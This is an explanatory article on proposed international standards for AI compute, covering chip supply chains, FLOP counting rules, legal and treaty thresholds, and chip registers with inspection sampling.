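# International standards for managing AI compute

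## What compute is and what international standards for it are meant to do

"Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. The proposed international standards are common rules for the compute behind advanced AI. They would set how governments and companies measure it, who must declare it, who may check how it is used, and whether anyone should have more or less of it. No such international standard is in force, but researchers have written proposals, and a few governments have national rules that cover some of these issues.

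### Chips, clusters and data centres

A chip is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. An AI chip is specialised for the vast numbers of multiplications and additions that AI needs done in parallel. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two main types. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the speciality of the American firm Nvidia, were developed from chips for drawing computer graphics and can handle many kinds of parallel work. The other type, which includes Google's Tensor Processing Unit, does a narrower set of operations.

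Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

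Two common units of compute are FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), which measures how fast a chip works, and FLOP, which measures how much arithmetic a whole job took. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each doing about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which makes 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the cluster. Running at full speed for a day, the cluster would do about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas for OpenAI, should reach about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At that speed, it would do the same work in under six minutes.

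A cluster is a large number of chips wired together to share one job, and a data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses, powers and cools them. The chips sit close together so that data can pass quickly between them. A single Nvidia cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so operators pump liquid over the chips and install rows of large chillers outdoors.

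### Training and inference

An AI model is essentially a large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that finds good values for these weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights along the way. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

Using more compute in training has reliably produced better AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reviews the evidence. As developers add compute, data and model size, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve known as a power law. The curve predicts average error better than it predicts particular skills, which can appear abruptly. Developers have responded to these gains by using more compute, and the amount used to train notable models has doubled about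 every six months since 2010.

Inference needs a lot of compute because it serves so many users. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that a training run does, but a popular service produces billions of answers. The older estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected put inference at 80 to 90 per cent of the AI work on Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI, a leading developer, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and development includes more than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes how companies run experiments at various scales before they start the run that produces a named model. A rule that applied only to final training runs would therefore miss most of a leading developer's compute.

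### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Proponents of governing AI through compute argue that these are much harder for a government to control. Sastry and colleagues gave four properties that set compute apart, and *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, later repeated them.

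Compute is detectable because a big AI data centre covers several football fields, needs as much electricity as a city, and has chillers outside. Epoch AI keeps a public database of such sites, built from satellite images, permits and other public documents. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. That is a lot for outsiders with no legal powers, and the rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI's staff mostly look for the largest and newest sites. But satellite images do not show who is using the chips inside a building or for what, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers rather than AI chips.

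Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Users must own chips or rent them, and a provider can cut off a renter's access. Nobody can exclude others from an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. People can still evade restrictions on compute, though. The UN board pointed out that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls.

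Compute is also quantifiable in a way that a research team's talent is not. An inspector can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth.

The last property of compute is its concentrated supply chain. According to Epoch AI and IAPS, several steps depend on one to three firms.

| Step | What happens | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers turn requirements into a blueprint of the circuit, often over a year or more | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
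| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet light prints the finest patterns on silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Fabrication | A plant builds up the circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps | TSMC (Taiwan), for nearly all leading chips |
| Memory | Specialised fast memory feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging | A plant joins processor and memory into one unit | TSMC |
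| Ownership and rental | Companies buy the chips, run data centres and rent out capacity | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |

The last row is only slightly less concentrated than the others. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies in it owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from such firms.

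The concentration of the AI supply chain in a few firms does not give any one government control of it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, mapped the positions that 47 countries and territories hold in the chain and found that firms often have their factories outside their home country. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its firms and four located on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a firm's home country nor the location of its factories is enough by itself to establish government control.

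This concentration may not last. Some critics of the American export controls argue that the controls push China to build its own supply chain, and Huawei already makes its chips through a separate one. The effect on world supply is small so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of its studies, includes a September 2026 estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

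Sastry and colleagues sorted the ways a government could use these properties into three functions. *Visibility* is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance through an international register of chips or reports from cloud companies. *Allocation* is changing who gets compute, and so which systems get built and when, through measures such as a subsidy for university researchers or a joint international project. *Enforcement* is stopping people who break the rules, perhaps by limiting how many chips can be wired together or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The nineteen authors disagreed about which of these measures, if any, would be a good idea.

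### Who has the compute

The most recent country figures, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, are based on customs records and domestic production data. They show that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same study, puts the US share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. It also puts China's share at 18 per cent when chips are counted regardless of speed, which is higher than its share of compute because China relies more on slower chips.

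An earlier count, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. It was based on a list of known clusters, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The drop from 15 to 10 per cent may therefore owe as much to the change of method as to any change in China. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), working with Epoch's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public. The American figure is more reliable, but it counts chips by location, and many clusters serve customers abroad through the cloud.

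### Three things that people call a standard

A *standard* can be a technical method of measurement that everyone uses to arrive at the same number. Without one, two companies can honestly quote different speeds for the same chip, because a chip runs roughly twice as fast when its arithmetic uses numbers of half the precision. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that methods for measuring training compute were not yet fully standardised.

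The word "standard" can also mean a rule about what owners or developers of compute should do. For example, a rule might say that providers should check who a customer is before renting out a large cluster. Banking has a similar rule, which requires institutions to identify their clients to prevent money laundering. Rules for compute may be voluntary, or a state may write them into law.

Finally, some people mean a binding limit on compute that applies to everyone or to a particular country. American export controls work as a limit, but the United States imposes them on other countries, which never agreed to them.

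It matters whether a proposal covers counting compute, reporting it or limiting it, because these require different amounts of agreement. Two rival states can adopt the same way of counting FLOP without accepting any duty. They cannot operate a limit without a way of counting, and in practice they would also want reporting rules.

### The proposal for an International Compute Governance Consortium

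The clearest request for international compute standards by name is *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 24 May 2024), a five-page commentary that is less detailed than a draft treaty. Its four authors worked at a think tank, now the Centre for Future Generations, and wrote at the invitation of an Italian institute during Italy's presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In October 2023, the G7 had published principles that called on AI developers to deal with risks across the whole life of a system. Behrens, Janků and colleagues observed that governments were mostly testing finished models, and that the tests were weak because experts understood so little of how the models worked inside. They wanted governance to begin before development, and they considered compute the most convenient lever for it.

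It asks the G7 to back an International Compute Governance Consortium that would develop standards for the "responsible use and distribution" of compute. These standards are mainly rules of conduct, in the terms above. The consortium would begin by collecting facts through two instruments.

One proposal is a Global Compute Registry. Anyone with a large cluster located or operating in a member state would report its location and capacity. Owners would also report changes of possession, especially when part of a cluster goes to a non-member state. Before giving anyone else access, at home or abroad, they would verify the user's identity and report the type of use, including whether the user was training a specialised or a general model and what risks they foresaw. Each year the registry would publish the world's total compute and a projection of its growth. The vast majority of AI models were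 expected to fall outside these requirements, since few need such large concentrations of chips.

The other instrument is a Compute Resource Impact Assessment. The consortium would use this protocol to define compute thresholds above which training counts as high-risk, and would revise them regularly. It would study how compute is distributed across sectors, populations and regions, on the grounds that uneven distribution holds back harmless research in poorer places and widens gaps in growth, education and jobs. It would also examine environmental effects, including the carbon footprint of clusters and chip manufacturing.

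The registry supplies visibility, the first of the three functions Sastry and colleagues describe, and the impact assessment prepares for allocation, but enforcement is mostly missing. Behrens and colleagues mention a possible later organisation that would manage access to compute and keep malicious or careless actors from getting enough of it to do serious damage. They specify no inspectors or penalties, however, so the registry as it stands would depend on owners telling the truth. They also do not say how large a cluster must be to count as "large-scale".

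Any country could join the consortium, and its members would govern it together. The stated reason for including China was that advanced AI poses extreme risks on a global scale, and coherent international action would be impossible without some major powers outside the G7. The suggested route was the G20, a wider group that includes China and India. The distribution of compute alone does not clearly justify including China, because the United States is in the G7 and a registry of G7 members would therefore cover well over 70 per cent of the compute added since 2022. The stronger argument is about risk and rivalry. China, the second-largest holder of compute, could produce a dangerous system, and the United States, the largest, has little reason to restrain itself alone.

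The proposal by Behrens and colleagues drew on disclosure rules in China and, in particular, two Western measures. It cited Executive Order 14110 as the precedent for its registry. The order, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total power of large clusters. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so that precedent is no longer in force in the country with most of the clusters. The European Union's AI Act, which received final approval three days before the proposal appeared, is still law. It requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

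### Safety goals, benefit goals and a conflict between them

The most modest safety goal is to let governments know about powerful new models before developers announce them, which is when governments used to find out. A second goal is to give evaluators time to test the models. The UN board described a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check for that notice before granting access to the chips. Evaluators would then learn of the model while decisions about it could still be made.

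The most ambitious safety goal is to keep dangerous projects from using large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues argued for intervening before a model is trained because, once it exists, someone can steal its weights or post them online, and a single copy runs on so few chips that a regulator is very unlikely to find it. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes a great many chips in a few places. They concede that the argument is weaker for specialised models that need little compute and can still do harm.

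The goals concerned with benefits are wider access to compute, more useful research and less environmental damage. University researchers have fallen far behind companies in access to compute, so fewer people outside industry can check companies' claims or work on problems with no commercial return. The environmental case is modest at present, at least for the climate as a whole. Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres accounted for about 1 per cent of US power use in late 2025, compared with 12 per cent for air conditioning, but projected that they could demand 5 per cent of the country's generation in 2027. The effects on a particular town or grid can be much larger.

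These aims can conflict, as the American export controls show. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, chiefly to slow China's military progress. The ban helps keep large amounts of compute from projects the US government considers dangerous. But the same chip can help train a weapons system or search for new drugs, and the ban applies according to the buyer and the hardware, regardless of purpose. Sastry and colleagues list the loss of potentially beneficial uses in the affected regions among the ban's drawbacks. A standard that blocked weapons work but allowed drug research would have to depend on how the chips were used. The registry that Behrens and colleagues proposed would record use, but it would rely on what owners reported.

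## Counting compute and setting thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a duty applies, such as notifying a regulator or testing a model for dangerous abilities. Several laws already contain one, and some proposed treaties would use thresholds to ban the largest training runs. Any threshold needs a counting rule, because two careful people can count the compute used in the same training run and get different totals.

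### Two ways to count a training run

One way starts from the model. Language models read training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a forward pass through the model produces a prediction, and a backward pass works out how to adjust each weight. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight and the backward pass about four, so the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

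where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each, U is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach) and L is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them do about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They would need 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 139 days, to train the model in the example.

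The European Commission (2025) gives both formulas in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act and applies them to eight small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but took more compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The model formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tests the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, P should include only the active weights.

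The hardware formula's weak point is utilisation, which typically lies between 20 and 60 per cent. An outsider who knew only the chips and dates in the example above could only place the total between 2.4 and 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 published estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggested that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. If limited to one method, they would choose the hardware count, because it does not require a developer to reveal its model's design or dataset size. But a hardware count cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, and it misses work on another company's machines.

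The Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.15 × 10²⁵, and so stay under a threshold of 10²⁵. Such an error matters little if the threshold only triggers paperwork and tests, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty that banned all runs above the threshold.

### What the count includes

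Developing a modern model takes many steps, and a counting rule has to specify which ones count toward the model's compute total. Developers run experiments that fail, and they use existing models to write synthetic data (artificial training examples). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also train new models on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, which is called distillation, and fine-tune other firms' models by training them a little further.

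The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly changes its weights. The table compares the Commission's guidelines with the advice of Erben and colleagues.

| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Leave out if only people learn from them | Leave out |
| Synthetic data | Count unless the data is public; include rejected samples | Leave out, since other models can reuse the data |
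| Reinforcement learning | No separate rule; the general rule covers it | Count the practice attempts as well as the weight changes |
| Distillation | Leave out the parent's training | Leave out the parent's training, count its work for the new model |
| Fine-tuning another firm's model | The modifier takes on a developer's duties above one third of the original compute | Add the original and the new compute together |
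| Number precision | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally |

The main disagreement is over synthetic data. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues objected that synthetic data resembles a human-written dataset, which adds no FLOP to the count, and that the share of rejected samples varies too much for a consistent count. They also acknowledged that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This leaves a loophole, since a developer could publish its synthetic data and exclude the compute used to generate it, though competitors could then use the data too.

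A rule that counts only the compute used to update a model's weights could miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so such a rule would have counted about 0.2 per cent of the total. The Commission's general rule is broad enough to cover the compute used to choose moves, but a sentence in the annex saying so would remove the doubt.

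The one-third rule for fine-tuning looks too generous. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, and greatly improved its reasoning. If a different firm had done this work, it would have used only a quarter as much compute as the original developer, so it would have avoided the duties for the model it had transformed. The Commission admits that few modifications now reach one third and describes the rule as forward-looking.

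To convert between chip types, a developer multiplies each chip's peak speed by its utilisation and running time and adds up the results. An Nvidia A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about a third of an H100. The developer must use the peak speed for the precision it trained in. The example cluster would run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so it would do nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 139 days. Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, is still reasonable, because Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. This rule may work less well for experimental models that replace most multiplications with simple additions.

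### The missing technical standard

Many companies invent their own rules for counting compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no generally accepted standard for compute accounting and asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE to start work on one. It also wanted cloud companies to issue usage reports in a common format, so that customers could add up their use across providers. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still found no standard method that worked across different kinds of model and training.

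The nearest substitutes are the European Commission's annex and a 2024 guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The annex is not binding, but it will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An international standard could take its formulas from these documents, since nobody seriously disputes them. Negotiators would still have to agree on the rows of the table above.

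### Thresholds in law

The EU has two thresholds. The Commission normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that only plays chess falls outside these rules, however much compute its training used. The draft guidelines set this threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models in its sample were non-commercial research projects that the Act should not cover.

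The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins, reasoning that they already have to reserve the chips in advance. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot get an exemption by promising safeguards. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

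In the United States, Executive Order 14110, now revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required reports on computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act, all of which came later, use the same figure.

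| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | From August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security | From August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports on training, security and test results | October 2023 to January 2025 |
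| California | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large firms | From January 2026 |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP | Risk management | From January 2026 |
| New York | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety framework and incident reports | From January 2027 |

The model in the worked example, at 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would face the EU's full set of duties but none of those that the other laws impose above 10²⁶ FLOP. None of these laws bans a model because of its size.

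*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all existing regimes relied on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or find runs that a developer had left out.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Treaty proposals include bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements and their verification, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

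| Proposal | Training: monitoring or licence above | Training: ban above | Clusters: monitoring or licence above | Clusters: ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

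The highest proposed threshold for a ban is 1,000 times the lowest. Two of the four proposals would have outlawed Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, while the other two would have required a licence for it. Scher and colleagues would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the work on a model after its main training run.

A limit of 16 H100s makes sense given the limits on training, though it looks extreme because the chips fit in two ordinary servers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, 10²³ in about six months and 10²⁴ in about five years. Someone with a slightly smaller, unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a training run that should be monitored (above 10²² FLOP), but would need more than five years to complete a banned one (above 10²⁴ FLOP). The hundredfold gap between the two thresholds gives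 inspectors that margin.

By the same calculation, Aguirre's proposal leaves a smaller safety margin. A cluster at its cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach the banned 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days at full speed, or in about ten months at 40 per cent utilisation. The cap would slow a violator, but licensing and inspection would have to provide most of the protection. Miotti and colleagues propose a cap a tenth as high, under which the same run would take more than three years even at full speed.

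Low thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more people can break a lower limit, and that the smaller sites they would need are harder to find.

### The case for thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the best-known defence of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which shares its main title with the later study for the Commission. They argued that training compute makes a good first filter because it correlates with a model's capabilities and a developer can easily calculate it before training starts. A cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model.

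They did not think compute should decide which safeguards a model needs. Crossing the threshold should lead to a notification and tests, and the test results should determine the safeguards. The threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The EU rules and the American order mostly worked this way. A treaty ban instead treats this crude first filter as the final decision. Al Ramiah and colleagues defended their ban by arguing that tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for. This is a fair point, but it does not make compute a more precise measure of danger.

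### Algorithmic progress

Critics of compute thresholds mainly object that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability each year. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the existing thresholds lacked a clear scientific basis.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026, which is below the strictest ban in the table. Across the full range, it would take between 2 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

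This is a projection from older models, and we lack firm measurements at the frontier. Erben and colleagues explained in 2025 that the necessary experiments are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. They suggested that regulators fund the experiments. Their evidence on small models is striking but narrow. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. With good synthetic data, researchers raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent more compute. Such small models are still less flexible than large ones across subjects.

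Heim and Koessler noted that efficiency gains could justify moving a threshold in either direction. The same capabilities take less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But more and smaller developers also pass the threshold, and society may learn to cope with capabilities that once seemed alarming, which are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that the Commission could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, still gave the EU threshold as 10²⁵.

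Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to see the newest models early should raise the threshold as training runs grow. A treaty that forbids a particular dangerous capability has to lower it as that capability takes less compute to achieve. The regulator's workload stays roughly constant, while the treaty's inspectors have to watch more small operators every year.

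### Compute after and outside the main training run

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute and never, to their knowledge, more than about 14 per cent for a large model. DeepSeek-R1 made that advice outdated within a year, and the Commission was right to count the compute used to improve a model after the main run. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that such improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

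A finished model can also give better answers if it uses more compute on each one during inference, for example by reasoning at length or by trying several solutions and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* compared the regimes in force and found that none imposes duties on inference. It concluded that training thresholds remain useful for spotting capable models but do not govern what happens to them after training. Erben and colleagues considered inference outside the scope of a rule for developers, since the customer often decides how much inference compute to use.

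A threshold on total inference would be a poor remedy. The example model does about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces, so it would have to write six billion answers of 10,000 tokens each to match its training compute. A popular homework assistant might reach that total, while an attacker who ran the model intensively on one problem would use far less. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users, which would catch the popular service but still miss the attacker.

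Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. This does not change the total FLOP, so a threshold on models still applies, provided that someone finds out about the run, but it does weaken thresholds on clusters. Rahman (2026) warned in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent methods could make frontier-scale training possible without a large data centre. Under the strictest proposal, a site with 15 H100s falls just below the limit and would need five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such sites would reach it in 19 days if the slow links between them did not slow training down. The links do slow it down, but the effect would have to be enormous to bring the time back to five years.

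Rahman recommended registering clusters by memory as well as speed, along with chip tracking, financial investigation and protection for whistleblowers. Memory is a useful second measure because common methods of distributed training keep a full copy of the model at every site. The example model's weights would fill 800 gigabytes, and training typically needs several times as much again for working data. Fifteen H100s hold 1,200 gigabytes, so small sites would struggle with the largest models, though they could still train smaller ones for a long time. A rule that counted all the chips one owner controls, wherever they are, would close more of the gap.

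### Revision, capability tests and company thresholds

The usual response to algorithmic progress is to revise the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission change its thresholds without a new law, and Al Ramiah and colleagues wanted regulators under a treaty to have similar powers. Erben and colleagues suggested two reviews a year. They also considered an automatic rule that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Regulators would not have to decide on each change, but developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading company could move the threshold for everyone by choosing what to disclose. The rule also would not work for a ban, because the limit would rise with the training runs it was supposed to stop.

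Capability tests can catch models that a compute threshold misses. The Commission can already classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. This is the best answer to distillation, where the parent model's compute is not counted. But tests need a finished model, so a regulator cannot use them to identify risks before training. Results also change with the wording of the questions, and a developer can train a model to do badly on the tests. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler wanted tests to follow the compute filter, not replace it.

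A threshold can also apply to a company instead of a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described the basic task as deciding which organisations must meet which obligations, and noted that AI thresholds had so far relied mainly on training compute. California's law now uses both kinds of threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework.

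A company threshold is harder to evade by splitting work into smaller runs. It can also cover experiments, which use much of a leading developer's compute and which the EU count leaves out. But revenue is a poor measure for an international standard, because a military laboratory has none and a new company may have billions from investors before it sells anything. The total compute an organisation controls would fit both cases better, but a regulator could apply that test only if it knew who controlled which chips.

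## Registering chips and data centres, and finding undeclared ones

A compute register is an official record of who owns large numbers of AI chips, where the chips are and who uses them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use. They still thought a regulator could set one up in under a year, because it needs no new technology. Data centre operators would report which chips they own and where they keep them, and would update the entry whenever a chip changed hands. Catching operators who leave something out would be harder than setting up the register.

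### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip is easiest to register when it is new. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants that fabricate leading AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking that runs from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. A register that followed chips to the end of their lives would need roughly these entries:

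| Step | What the register would record | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Number of working chips of each design | Chip plant |
| Testing and packaging | Serial number of each finished unit; number of rejects | Packaging plant |
| Sale | Buyer, quantity and destination | Chip designer, server maker or distributor |
| Installation | Building, owner and size of the cluster | Data centre operator |
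| Rental | Large customers and how much compute they use | Cloud provider |
| Resale or relocation | New owner and new address | Seller and buyer |
| Scrapping | Serial number and evidence of destruction | Owner and recycler |

At many of these steps, a regulator can compare two parties' figures. If a packaging plant reports shipping 100,000 chips and buyers report receiving 97,000, the regulator has 3,000 serial numbers to trace. This check becomes less reliable later in a chip's life, because the first sale is usually between large companies, while a resale may be between two small traders who would both rather not report it. An owner could also report a working chip as broken and then sell it, so the regulator should ask for the remains before closing the chip's entry.

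Chips already in use have no such trail. Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, countries would declare their AI data centres and the chips in them, and international inspectors would check a random sample of chips at each site. Sampling is less likely to reveal a problem when only a few chips are missing. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips but has moved 100 of them elsewhere. An inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. If only 10 are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the inspector would have to check about 2,600 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent.

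An operator that has moved chips elsewhere can bring them back for an inspection if it knows the date. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this criticism of a US bill that allows "periodic" audits, and argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is practical and correct. Where visits would be too rare, Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and perimeter controls, and they see a precedent for these in nuclear weapons treaties.

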